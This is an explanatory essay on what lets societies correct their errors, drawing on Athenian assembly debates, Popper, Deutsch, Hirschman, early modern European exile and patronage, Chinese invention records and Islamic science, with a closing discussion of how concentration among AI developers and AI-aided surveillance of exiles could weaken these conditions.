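# Which historical conditions let societies correct their errors, and how AI could erode them

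## What a society needs in order to correct its errors

Every society holds some false beliefs and follows some bad policies, but societies differ in how long these mistakes last. *Error correction* is how a society notices a mistaken belief or policy, hears the objection, judges it and changes course. It works best where there is a *tradition of criticism*, a lasting practice in which people may challenge accepted ideas and sometimes gain by doing so. Athens had such a tradition in the fifth century BC, and parts of Europe have had one since about the seventeenth. Other societies had one and lost it. Scholars have attributed the difference to competition between neighbouring states, financial support for thinkers, the strength of censorship, the rules for removing rulers, and many other factors. The question has become practical again because many people now read, write and check information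 through artificial intelligence.

### The four steps

Correction can be split into four steps:

1. Someone notices the error.
2. That person can say so, to people who matter, at a bearable cost.
3. The people who hear the objection judge it on its merits, whoever made it and whomever it embarrasses.
4. Those in charge change course, or others replace them.

A complete failure at any one step stops the process, however well the others go. If nobody notices that a remedy kills patients, free speech is no help. If a doctor notices but keeps quiet for fear of losing her job, her colleagues have nothing to judge. If she speaks up but they side with the most senior man in the hospital because of his rank, her evidence has no effect. And a ministry can accept every finding in a report without acting on it.

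Partial failures are more common, and the weakest step matters most in them. In a hypothetical example, three steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fourth succeeds 10% of the time, so an objection gets through all four about 7% of the time. Making the three strong steps perfect raises that to only 10%, while raising the weak step to 90% raises it to 66%. Persistence also helps, since twenty independent attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success. But attempts are rarely independent, because whatever blocked the first usually blocks the next, and repetition cannot help if any step always fails.

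Later steps also affect earlier ones. Someone who expects to be ignored has little reason to speak, and therefore little reason to look for errors. People may even profess a view in public that they reject in private, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. A failure at the second step then looks like agreement.

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions and write. It may affect all four steps because people can use the same system to look for mistakes, to write objections or filter out other people's, to weigh the evidence, and to advise those in charge or carry out their orders.

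### Two decisions in Athens

In 428 BC Mytilene, the chief city of the island of Lesbos, revolted against Athens during Athens's long war with Sparta. It surrendered the next year. The Athenian assembly, where all adult male citizens could speak and vote, decided in anger to kill all the city's men and enslave the women and children. A warship left with the order for Paches, the Athenian commander there.

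According to the historian Thucydides, by the next morning many citizens thought it savage to destroy a whole city for what some of its people had done. Envoys from Mytilene and their Athenian friends got the magistrates to put the question to the assembly again. Cleon, who had carried the first motion, told the meeting that a city that keeps reopening its decisions is weak, and hinted that anyone who argued the other side had taken a bribe. His opponent Diodotus answered that such hints deprive a city of advisers, because honest people keep quiet when they expect suspicion. He appealed to Athens's interest, not pity. He argued that the threat of death does not deter rebels, because they expect to win, and that a city that knows surrender means death will hold out to the end. Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands.

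That left the fourth step, with the first ship about a day and a night ahead. The second crew ate barley mixed with wine and oil at their oars and slept in turns. The first crew, on an ugly errand, had not hurried. Paches had already read the decree and was about to carry it out when the second ship came in. (The Athenians did still execute the men whom Paches had picked out as leaders of the revolt, a little over a thousand by the figure in Thucydides' text.)

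Twenty-one years later, in 406 BC, an Athenian fleet beat the Spartans off the Arginusae islands, close to Lesbos. There was a storm, the Athenians failed to rescue the crews of their wrecked ships, and many men drowned. Six of the eight generals went home to answer for it. According to the historian Xenophon, a speaker named Callixenus moved that the assembly judge all the generals by a single vote, without separate trials. Euryptolemus objected that the motion was illegal and summoned Callixenus to answer for it in court. The crowd shouted that it was monstrous to stop the people from doing whatever they wished, and someone proposed trying the objectors along with the generals. The objectors withdrew the summons. Several presiding officials refused to put the motion to a vote, but under the same threat all of them except the philosopher Socrates gave way. Euryptolemus still argued for separate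 trials and won the first show of hands, but he lost a second vote, and the Athenians executed the six generals. They soon regretted it and voted to prosecute the men who had misled them.

The assembly was the same institution in 427 and 406, so its constitution alone cannot explain the difference. A failure to notice the error cannot explain it either, because people saw it sooner in 406, before the vote. But objecting had become more dangerous, since objectors could now be tried with the accused, and the generals were judged together, so nobody could weigh their cases separately. The Athenians of 427 also had a day to change their minds while their order crossed the sea, whereas the executions in 406 took place at home, which left no time to reconsider.

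Luck played a large part in both cases. If the ship carrying the reprieve had met a headwind, or a few more Athenians had voted with Cleon, Athens would have come to regret Mytilene too. The two votes therefore don't prove that Athens lost its ability to correct itself in between.

### Popper: how to limit the damage

Plato grew up in Athens during that war and later saw its citizens vote to execute Socrates. He concluded that the wrong people were ruling. Karl Popper (1902–1994) drew nearly the opposite lesson after seeing democracy collapse in his native Austria. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he saw democracy as a protection against tyranny that did not depend on voters being wise.

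Popper started from fallibilism, the view that there is a truth but anyone may be wrong about it, even everyone at once. In the lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, he argued against asking for the best source of knowledge. If a newspaper reports that the prime minister is returning early to London, a doubter could ask for the paper's source, then for that source's source, and so on without end, because every witness relies on things he did not himself observe. A sensible person would call the prime minister's office and check. Popper therefore replaced the question about sources with the question of how we can hope to detect and eliminate error. His answer was to criticize other people's theories and, if we can, our own. Self-criticism is desirable but not indispensable, because others may criticize our theories for us, so a society can correct its errors even if its thinkers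 are stubborn and vain, provided they are free to criticize each other.

Popper treated politics in the same way. Since any authority may err, he thought it better to ask how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage than to ask who should rule. In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) described the problem as how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, and expressly declined to claim that majorities are usually right. On his reading, the Athenians knew that their own majorities could be wrong. They used ostracism, a vote to banish a man who might become too powerful, as a precaution that implied no guilt.

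Policy, too, should proceed by trial and error. Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time and watch what happened, because if many things change at once, nobody can tell which change did the harm. Planners who remake a whole society at once tend to need great power and to silence critics. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they then lose the feedback they need to judge how their plans are going.

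Arginusae fits this theory poorly, because the majority itself erred and there was no ruler to dismiss. But Popper also held that no majority should have the right to abandon the rule of law. Euryptolemus was making much the same point when the crowd shouted him down.

### Deutsch: errors that nobody thinks of

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, places the main obstacle earlier, in ideas that leave people unable to criticize them. In *The Evolution of Culture* (Deutsch, 2023; written in 1994), he divides societies into static ones, which change too slowly for their members to notice, and dynamic ones. He argues that an idea is hard to preserve for generations because each new holder has to work it out from other people's words and behaviour, and will then vary it, criticize it and perhaps drop it. Some ideas survive because people with very different purposes examine them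 and find them useful. Deutsch calls these rational memes (a meme is an idea that shapes behaviour and passes from person to person). Anti-rational memes survive by disabling their holders' ability to criticize them, for instance through guilt or fear instilled in childhood.

On this theory, censorship is "only ever a secondary, mopping-up operation". Deutsch argues that a better idea, once someone has it, is very hard to stamp out. If one farmer finds a slightly easier way to grow food, he tells his neighbours, they tell theirs, and the change raises new problems that give other people ideas. When this happens across a whole population for several generations, it transforms the society. Static societies do not change this way, so Deutsch infers that hardly anyone in them has such ideas in the first place, and that the society must have disabled its members' creativity when they were children.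 He suspects that coercion is the cause, but says his argument does not depend on it.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because the farmer may have had his idea and kept it to himself, tried it in a bad year, or had no grain to spare for an experiment. The historian Kevin Jon Fernlund, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies*, makes the related objection that before science, people had no way of testing whether a new idea was true or useful, so their conservatism was not irrational. If he is right, the trouble lay in the third step, not the first. Deutsch is also too quick to say that no society before the modern West changed fast enough for its members to notice. People in Song-dynasty China (960–1279) saw printed books spread and paper money arrive.

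Still, his disagreement with Popper matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Popper's model of a closed society, Sparta, as a place of rigid censorship and strict limits on contact with foreigners, and those are measures against ideas that people already have or might pick up. If they do most of the work, criticism should revive soon after the censor leaves. If Deutsch is right it should take a generation or more, because people first have to learn how to do it. The two also have different errors in mind. An election can remove a bad minister. It cannot remove a bad way of raising children, which in Deutsch's view is where the worst errors sit. (Popper did not think institutions were everything, either. He believed that the freedom and responsibility of an open society make many people anxious, and that they may long for a closed one.)

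### Hirschman: leaving or complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman describes two main active responses to a disappointing organization. Members or customers can complain while staying, which he calls *voice*, or go elsewhere, which he calls *exit*. Both can lead to correction. The people in charge learn from complaints what is wrong. They learn from departures only that something is wrong, but departures are harder to ignore because the organization loses money, taxpayers or talent.

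Leaving and complaining affect each other. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight, but actual departures can weaken it, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, are often the first to go. Popper's remedy depends on citizens who stay and vote, so it does little to address critics who are already abroad. Hirschman held that their departure may push a government to improve or may simply rid it of its opponents. Two of the eight generals of Arginusae never went home to face the assembly, which saved their lives but did nothing to correct the Athenians' judgment.

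### What history can show

None of these theories has had a clean test, and history is unlikely to provide one, partly because there are few cases. Deutsch counts only one long-lived dynamic society. A more generous historian might find a dozen traditions of criticism, but they borrowed from each other, so they provide much less evidence than a dozen independent cases would. For example, scholars in Baghdad translated Greek science, and Latin Europe later learned much of it from Arabic texts.

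The surviving texts are also a biased sample. Later copyists decided which ancient books lasted, and most of what we know about Sparta comes from outsiders. The poets Alcman and Tyrtaeus worked there in the seventh century BC, though Sparta is commonly said to have contributed nothing to the arts. Silence is even harder to interpret, because putting critics on trial leaves court records and frightening them into silence does not. A count of persecutions can therefore make the more effective censor look milder. If Deutsch is right that static societies prevent people from even forming critical thoughts, archives will never contain evidence of that suppression.

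Agreement among historical sources proves less than it seems to, because they may all depend on one spurious source. *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance* makes this point against the philosopher David Hume, who accepted the date of Caesar's murder on the unanimous testimony of historians. We know the debate over Mytilene through Thucydides, who admitted that he composed speeches to suit the occasion while keeping to the general sense of what was said, so Diodotus's remarks about honest advisers may be partly Thucydides's own. Arginusae has a second account, by Diodorus, but it was written centuries later, and in it the charge concerns the unburied dead more than the men left to drown.

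The conditions also tend to occur together. Early modern Europe had rival states, printing, universities, growing trade and news of unknown continents at the same time, so its success cannot show which of them was necessary. The best way to separate them is to find places where one condition changed and the rest stayed much the same, such as two similar towns of which only one got a new censor. Even then, researchers have to ask why that town got the censor, because the reason could itself explain later differences between the two.

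Finally, nobody can count corrected errors, so researchers use proxies such as publications per scholar. A court that pays for commentaries on approved books will raise that figure without correcting anything. The ratio can even rise during a purge. If ten scholars have written thirty works, they average three each. If a purge drives out five who wrote only five of those works between them, the average among the rest rises to five, although the town has lost half its scholars and perhaps all its critics.

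## Rival states and critics who could leave

Hirschman warned that critics who go abroad may only rid their country of opposition. Early modern Europe is the best evidence that they can do more. A writer in trouble with one ruler could often find another nearby who tolerated him or was glad to annoy the first. He could then keep writing in Latin for readers in both countries.

### Why division helps

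The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, traces the argument to David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that division into small states favours learning by "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power". Division limits power because a king's officers cannot make arrests abroad, so a critic he wants to silence can leave. By authority Hume meant reputation, which he thought just as destructive to free inquiry, because people who admire a thinker stop checking what he says. Neighbouring states are jealous of each other, so they check each other's thinkers. Hume's example was Descartes, whose philosophy captivated France in the late seventeenth century until other nations found its weak points. So rival states can help at two of the four steps: critics can object at a bearable risk, and foreigners who don't defer to a doctrine can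 judge it.

Mokyr finds no European state that stood out as unusually tolerant. He argues instead that suppression failed because rulers could not coordinate it. They could silence a heretic for good only if every authority he might flee to agreed that he was one, and after the Reformation such agreement was rare. The friar Tommaso Campanella spent twenty-seven years in a Neapolitan jail for plotting against Spanish rule, but he ended his life as an honoured guest in Paris, partly because the French were keen to embarrass Spain.

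A critic is more likely to find refuge when there are more states, even if no state becomes more tolerant. If each of *n* independent states tolerates an idea with probability *p*, all of them reject it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one tolerates it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1, the chance of refuge is 10% in a single empire, about 41% with five states, and about 88% with twenty.

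This result depends mostly on the states deciding independently. If the twenty states form four blocs, each following one authority, the chance falls to 34%. With two blocs it is 19%, and if all twenty follow one authority it is back to 10%. Medieval Europe had many rulers but was often close to that last case. In 1415 a church council at Constance condemned the Czech reformer Jan Hus, and he was burned despite King Sigismund's safe-conduct. A century later, the Elector of Saxony hid Martin Luther from both pope and emperor. Even after that, rulers who agreed on little else could agree to suppress a particular idea. Michael Servetus, who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553 and reached Calvin's Geneva, where Protestants burned him.

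A refuge for critics also does little to correct errors if their work doesn't reach readers elsewhere. In a column for VoxEU drawn from his book *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr points out that writing a learned book has a large fixed cost, so a small state may not have enough readers to make it worthwhile. European scholars could reach a wider audience because they shared Latin, and because printers and a much better post carried their work across borders. They called their network the Republic of Letters. In 1628 the English physician William Harvey published his theory that the blood circulates. A fellow doctor wrote fifty years later that "all the schools of Europe murmured" and condemned it. Eminent physicians eventually confirmed the theory.

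The Chinese scholar Chu Shun-shui found refuge abroad but had no network to carry his work back to China. He fled after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644. According to Mokyr, the authorities in Annam (now part of Vietnam) imprisoned him, and Japan twice refused to let him stay before accepting him. He gained a following there and advised a great lord. But his work remained unknown in China until a new generation of refugees came across it in Japan after 1898, more than two centuries after his death.

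### Why Europe stayed divided

In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel observes that in many other parts of the world one large empire tended to follow another, but after Rome fell nobody united most of Europe again. He traces the modern world to the lack of a successor. According to *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review essay in the Journal of Economic Literature, he thinks a successor was highly unlikely once Rome had fallen.

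Mokyr is less confident. In a passage of *A Culture of Growth* quoted in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (Bray, 2017), he writes that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have left Europe under an obscurantist Catholic regime. Scheidel may also be right that Europe would have kept its many states, because enough separate governments could have imposed the same orthodoxy without an empire.

Competition between states also doesn't automatically make them freer. It rewards those that can raise taxes and armies, and under that pressure the Warring States of ancient China became more and more centralized until one of them conquered the rest. Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle* reproduces extracts in which Scheidel argues that Europe mostly avoided this because power was also divided within each state. Kings had a claim to rule, but lords had many of the soldiers,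 and the church and the towns had resources of their own.

Subjects who were able to move could use that division to bargain with their rulers. In a model by the political scientists Mark Dincecco and Yuhua Wang, quoted in The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?*, elites in a fragmented region can credibly threaten to move abroad unless the ruler grants them political freedom. In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit strengthens their voice, and it can work without anybody leaving. In the 1750s Voltaire bought an estate at Ferney, inside France but close enough to the border to escape if he had to.

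### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch Republic had both kinds of division. It was a small state among large rivals, and its seven provinces guarded their powers against a weak central government. Town magistrates had much influence over what printers could publish without being punished, so a book that was unwelcome in one town might be printed in the next.

Galileo benefited from Dutch printing without leaving Italy. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition made him renounce the motion of the earth, banned his *Dialogue* on the subject and confined him, and he spent most of his remaining years at his house near Florence. Although he could not leave, the manuscript of his last book, the *Discorsi*, went to the Elzevir firm in Leiden, which printed it in 1638, beyond the reach of the Inquisition and its Index of forbidden books. The book laid out a new science of motion and another of the strength of materials.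 In the dedication, Galileo professed surprise that the printers had got hold of it.

Other critics came in person, over several generations. Descartes lived in the Republic for about twenty years. The educational reformer Comenius, who had lost his family and his books while fleeing one war after another, settled in Amsterdam in 1657. In 1681 the French government closed the Protestant academy where the philosopher Pierre Bayle taught, and he found a post in Rotterdam. The public hangman in Paris burned one of his books, which drew more attention to it. The French also jailed his brother Jacob, reputedly because they could not reach Pierre, and Jacob died in prison.

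The Dutch did not always tolerate foreign critics, and they could be harsher with their own. The jurist Hugo Grotius received a life sentence in 1619, but escaped in a book chest and took refuge in Paris. Adriaan Koerbagh, who published ideas like Spinoza's in plain Dutch, died in an Amsterdam prison in 1669. Spinoza's Amsterdam publisher falsely gave Hamburg as the place of publication on one title page to mislead the censors. Bayle had to answer charges that he favoured atheists, and in 1693 he lost his post. But his penalty was mild. He trimmed the offending passages from his book, and so many buyers objected that his publisher printed the original text at the back.

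This record leaves some doubt about how many refuges Europe had. A critic would have about an 88% chance of finding shelter if twenty states each independently had a 10% chance of tolerating his idea. He would have the same chance if one state had an 88% chance of tolerating it and the other nineteen never did. Mokyr favours something like the first picture, and it fits the fact that Grotius and Hobbes both fled to Paris. If the second is closer to the truth, European criticism depended heavily on one small country, the Dutch Republic, which Louis XIV's armies nearly conquered in 1672.

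### Scholars who moved and cities that drew them

Mokyr tried to test his account with biographical data on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. He reasoned that if rulers gradually learned that suppression was futile, fewer people would need to flee, so mobility should fall even as travel became easier. About 36% of the sample died outside the state where they were born, or 17% not counting moves within Italy, Germany and Britain. Counting those moves, the share fell from 50% for those born between 1500 and 1550 to 34% for those born between 1700 and 1750.

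The fall fits his argument but does little to prove it. Scholars also moved to study or find work, and Mokyr says that separating the motives would take a careful study of each life. He also states that all three of his measures show mobility declining, but one of them, the average distance between birthplace and place of death, rose from 265 miles for people born in the early sixteenth century to 384 miles for those born in the early eighteenth. More seriously, as he acknowledges, a count of exiles misses the cases where the threat to leave worked best, because nobody had to carry it out.

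In *Creativity over time and space*, the economists Serafinelli and Tabellini (2022) studied what happened when European cities became communes, which governed themselves, protected personal and economic freedoms and often took in religious and political exiles. They took 21,906 people notable in the arts, scholarship, science or business from Freebase, a public database that drew heavily on Wikipedia, and matched them to cities from the eleventh century to the nineteenth. They compared each city with its own past and allowed for changes common to all cities in a given century, so permanent advantages such as a good harbour cannot explain their result.

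Becoming a commune was associated with a rise of about 25% in births of notable people per inhabitant in the same century, compared with the average, and a further rise in the next. The inflow of notable people from other cities nearly doubled. Population growth did not predict a city's creative periods, nor did skilled workers' wages in the thirty or so cities with records. But a rich town might have won its freedom because it was already becoming livelier. To address this, Serafinelli and Tabellini also estimated the effect using only the part of each city's change in status that they could predict from how many other cities in its region were communes. Independence often spread in regional waves when an outside power weakened. The estimated effect on births rose to almost 50%. This method assumes that a regional wave affected a city's creativity only through the city's own institutions,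 which is debatable because ideas and people also travelled between neighbouring towns.

The early data are also thin. The database has only 45 notable births for the twelfth century, when more cities became communes than in any other century, compared with more than 15,000 for the nineteenth. It also contains more artists and performers than scholars, so a city could score well without producing any critics. The doubled inflow is the result most relevant to exit, since it suggests that talented people did move towards freer places. The study is better evidence for self-government within states than for rivalry between them.

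### Inventions in united and divided China

China is a useful comparison because it was united in some periods and divided in others. Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, and his Chinese collaborators spent six years digitizing records of inventions compiled by Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, and by Chinese scholars. Huang says in The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) that the database has more than 10,000 entries, from the fifth century BC to the end of the nineteenth century. They divided the number of inventions in each period by China's population at the time.

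Huang found a peak from the fourth century BC to the sixth century AD, a decline until the thirteenth century and a second decline after that, according to *Lessons of History* (2023), an account of one of his lectures by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, he places the high point between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and the Sui dynasty's reunification in the late sixth century, and calls this period China's "European moment". Several states competed then, talented people moved between them, and Buddhism and Daoism flourished alongside Confucianism. The Sui then created the civil service examinations, which Huang thinks drew ambitious men into a single career and, later, a single doctrine.

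The pattern is striking but far from conclusive. Huang's long peak includes more than four centuries when the Qin and Han dynasties ruled a united China. When China broke up again for about fifty years in the tenth century, inventiveness did not surge. Huang suggests that the period was too short or that Confucian orthodoxy had already taken hold, and he admits that this is a weaker defence. The Song dynasty also fits the pattern poorly, because it ruled a largely unified empire and, by Huang's account, produced gunpowder, printing and the compass. He replies that the earlier period still ranks first when major inventions are weighted more heavily.

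Dividing by population raises the same problem as using ratios during a purge. Centuries of civil war killed many people and left governments less able to count the survivors, so the denominator is smaller and less certain. In April 2024 the full study was still a book in progress, and Huang (2024) introduced its findings in *Reframing the Needham Question* with the words "if valid".

War may also explain the pattern better than freedom does. According to the Centre for Quantitative History, Zhiwu Chen, Senhao Hu and Zhan Lin argue that war was the main source of demand for new technology in China, so unification reduced that demand. Huang replies that demand doesn't produce inventions unless people are free to think of them. He plans to count military and civilian inventions separately, which would be a good test. If the surge was mostly in weapons, division increased invention by making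 rulers fund better arms, and the surge had little to do with whether anyone could tell those rulers they were wrong.

### Divided regions without a scientific revolution

Many regions were politically divided for long periods and had no scientific revolution. Mokyr names India, the Middle East and Africa, and says they lacked Europe's combination of many states with a single community of scholars. This explanation fits small, isolated societies better than it fits the Middle East, where scholars from Spain to Central Asia shared Arabic, or India, where scholars in many states used Sanskrit and Persian.

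Printing may have made the difference, since Europeans had printed books from the 1450s, whereas Ottoman presses for books in Arabic script began only in the 1720s. But an explanation becomes hard to refute if we add another condition for every counterexample. Europe had many states and a common learned language for centuries before 1500 without a scientific revolution, so division and a shared language were clearly not enough even there. It is safer to say that they help criticism survive once it exists. They help explain why nobody could suppress Galileo's physics, but are less useful for explaining why a Galileo appeared at all, which Deutsch would call the harder question.

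### The cost in war

The hostility between states that gave heretics refuge abroad also led to wars. Mokyr thinks the gains were larger in the very long run, but he lists among the harms the French religious wars of 1572–1598 and the German war of 1618–1648, which killed millions. Scheidel puts it more bluntly, in a line quoted by the Cato Institute, saying that humanity "paid a staggering price for modernity". War also killed critics, including the logician Petrus Ramus, who had built a career on attacking Aristotle. He returned to Paris under a royal promise of protection and died in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572.

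Unity had advantages in ordinary years. *Unified China and Divided Europe*, an article in the International Economic Review, argues that China's centralized government taxed people less than European rulers did, and that its population therefore grew faster in peacetime. But occasional disasters hit China harder. A Chinese farmer in a peaceful century might reasonably have preferred living under a unified state. Claiming that Europe's divisions were worth it means weighing the prosperity of people born after 1800 against the lives of those who died before, and neither group chose that tradeoff. With nuclear weapons, a similar tradeoff could do far more harm.

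### What AI does to exit

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. As people come to rely on language models to write, translate and look things up, the companies that train them gain some of the power that princes had over printers. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of letting its model help with a given unwelcome argument. The chance that at least one will is 27% if they decide independently, but 10% if all three follow the same law or give way to the same public outcry.

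Most criticism has much better odds than that. If each company would help with probability 0.9, one is usually enough and three make help almost certain. A refusal is also much milder than being burned at the stake, since the user can still write the pamphlet herself. So concentration mainly endangers ideas that almost every developer thinks repellent or too risky. Most of those ideas are probably bad, but people also said that about Galileo's idea that the Earth moves, which was right. The danger will grow if people lose the habit of writing and researching without a model, and it would be much greater if someone used AI to seize power outright.

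Open-weight models are the closest modern equivalent to a press in Leiden. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a private copy, and the developer can neither recall it nor see what people ask it. Users can also retrain it. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors.

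Open-weight models offer only a limited exit. The best ones come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed models. The largest need several expensive data-centre chips, so most people have to rent access from a hosting company, which can refuse them. Retraining can remove a learned refusal more easily than it can add facts that were never in the training data. A language model can also look dated within a year, whereas a copy of the *Discorsi* was as useful in 1700 as in 1638, so users depend on a few companies continuing to give new models away.

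US chip policy now affects that supply. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to get round limits on importing the chips. Moonshot, which publishes the weights of leading models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

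The rule makes several developers depend on one licensing office in Washington, though it shuts none of them down. Fewer decisions are then independent, even if the number of companies stays the same. In the short run that probably weakens exit, because the rule affects the makers of the best open models. In the long run it could strengthen exit by pushing China to build a chip industry that the United States cannot control. The rule also has security reasons behind it, since an army or a secret police can use the same chips. And Chinese developers answer to Beijing, so they are not an obvious refuge for its critics.

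Surveillance is probably the larger threat to people who leave their country. The French government could punish Bayle only through his brother. Governments still put pressure on exiles through relatives at home, and AI makes it easier to identify those who criticize them. Software can read exiles' posts in any language, compare the style of an anonymous essay with signed ones, and pick out faces in film of a demonstration abroad. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to watch social media for protests in Western countries. The users' own documents described passing the results to Chinese security services. The tool appeared to run on an open-weight model, so models that anyone can copy also help governments monitor critics abroad.

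This kind of reach affects every refuge at once. Suppose a government can frighten half its exiles into silence wherever they live. The 88% chance of being heard from at least one of twenty states falls to 44%, and even a thousand host states could not raise it above 50%. The half is an invented figure, and nobody has a good estimate of the real share, partly because exiles who fall silent seldom say why. A government that can watch its exiles may still be unable to harm them, because host governments can expel foreign agents and refuse extradition. Governments can also harm exiles without AI, as when Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018.

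AI has also given exiles a better way to reach foreign readers than Latin once did. Only a small educated minority could read Descartes or Grotius in Latin, whereas machine translation lets a refugee write in her own language and reach readers almost anywhere within minutes. It also lets people at home read foreign criticism of their government without learning another language, if they can get hold of it.

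## Who pays the critics

Pierre Bayle was safe in exile, but he still needed an income. After he lost his teaching post in Rotterdam, he lived mainly on payments from his publisher. Most critics need a *patron*, meaning any person or body whose money or posts support scholars, writers or journalists. A patron can silence a critic without a censor's help by stopping the payments. Long before that happens, people learn which questions they can ask and stay employed. Both the number of patrons and what each expects in return therefore matter.

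### How princes came to reward openness

For most of European history, people who discovered something useful had good reasons to hide it. Craftsmen guarded their recipes, merchants guarded their trade routes, and alchemists thought ordinary people unfit to know nature's secrets. In the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, some scholars began to publish their discoveries quickly. *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, by the economic historian Paul David (2001), begins its explanation of this change with the people who paid those scholars.

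Princes kept scholars at court partly for practical work such as gunnery and mapmaking, and partly for display. A practical discovery might be worth most if kept secret, but a discovery could glorify a prince only if people heard about it. Princes also competed for prestige, so each wanted scholars more famous than his rivals'.

Then natural philosophy became mathematical. A duke could decide for himself whether he liked a portrait, but he could not judge a proof about conic sections, and he risked embarrassment if his mathematician turned out to be a fraud or a heretic. So princes mostly left the judging to other mathematicians, and anyone who wanted a post had to impress his peers by showing them his work. Mathematicians wrote to each other about new results, set public problems, offered prizes and held contests. In David's view, this is how disclosure became the way to get paid. It also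 brought new ideas before the people best able to find mistakes in them.

The contests fit his account less well than the letters do, because a contest rewards people for showing that they can solve a problem, not for explaining how. The Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a famous contest in 1535 because he could solve a kind of cubic equation that almost nobody else could. He kept his method secret to keep winning, and was furious when Girolamo Cardano published it in 1545.

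The second half of David's model explains why scholars got good terms. Few princes paid well or reliably enough for a scholar to depend on just one, so he served several. Economists call this *common agency*, where several people, none of them fully informed, try to get work out of the same agent. The outcome depends on what they are buying. Glory for one prince does little for another, since Galileo could name Jupiter's moons after the Medici or after the king of France, but not both. Each prince also knew that a scholar might use his salary to do work that pleased somebody else. David argues that patrons in this position offer only weak rewards for exclusive loyalty, and that competition lets the scholar keep more of the value of what he knows, as money or as freedom. With practical knowledge, such as the design of a better pump, each prince instead has a reason to wait for a neighbour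 to pay for it, because he can then copy it.

An auction is simpler than David's model but shows why rival patrons matter. Suppose a mathematician can earn 20 ducats a year by teaching, and his fame is worth 100 ducats to one court and 90 to another. If only the first court wants him, it can hire him for slightly more than 20. If both bid, the first has to offer more than 90, and he may take some of that as freedom to choose his own problems. If the two courts agree not to compete, the first can again hire him for slightly more than 20.

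Galileo understood the market for patronage. In 1609 the Venetian senate was so impressed by his telescope that it raised his salary at Padua to 1,000 florins. In 1610 he named the moons he had discovered around Jupiter after the Medici, and moved to their court in Florence for comparable pay and no duty to teach. He also urged the grand duke to give telescopes to other rulers, which advertised the discovery and let strangers check it. But Medici patronage did not keep him safe. His friend Sagredo warned that he would be less free in Florence than in Venice, which had recently defied the pope. When the Inquisition summoned Galileo to Rome in 1632, the next grand duke let him be sent there.

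David does not test his interpretation. He reports that Europeans founded about 2,500 learned societies between 1500 and 1800, at least 700 of them in the sixteenth century, and that most of the early ones had interests other than science. The simplest version of his interpretation, that people invented academies because princes had trouble judging mathematicians, therefore cannot be right. David accepts this and says that scientists adopted a form of organization that others had already built.

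The system also protected some kinds of criticism much more than others. A court mathematician who refuted Aristotle, or another prince's mathematician, raised his patron's standing, but he gained nothing by proving that the grand duke's taxes were ruining the peasants.

### From the bureaucracy to the madrasa

The medieval Islamic world also had rival courts, and for several centuries its science was probably the most advanced anywhere. *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (Chaney 2023) argues that this science declined because one kind of patron replaced another.

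The early patrons, who paid for translations of Greek science after the Abbasid dynasty took power in 750, were mostly state officials. They did so because algebra and trigonometry helped in their work, scientific learning helped people win appointments, and reasoned argument weakened conservative religious leaders, who were their rivals for power. From the eleventh century, in a change that historians call the Sunni Revival, secular bureaucracies shrank and religious leaders gained influence. Salaried posts increasingly went to people trained in religious law, many of them at colleges called madrasas, so ambitious students had good reason to study law before astronomy, or instead of it.

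To measure the change, Chaney combined a database of authors whose works are held in modern libraries, 31 historical biographical dictionaries and a database of scholars from Islamic Spain and its neighbours, which gave him 42,748 authors. He analysed the 31,888 who died between 800 and 1500, who he estimates were about 40% of all authors working there at the time. He classified them by searching their records for terms that indicate scientific work or a particular kind of post, then compared each century with the period before the Revival. The table gives the shares by century of death.

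| Share of authors | 800s | 900s | 1000s | 1100s | 1200s | 1300s | 1400s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Secular bureaucrats | 3.0% | 5.2% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Affiliated with a madrasa | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 7.8% | 7.2% |

The percentages imply about 211 scientists for the 900s and only 40 for the 1400s, so the fall in their share was not just a result of other kinds of author multiplying. But 40 is a small number to base a theory on. The timing also does not fit neatly, because the share of scientists hardly changed between the 1000s and the 1200s, while the share of authors in madrasas rose more than eightfold.

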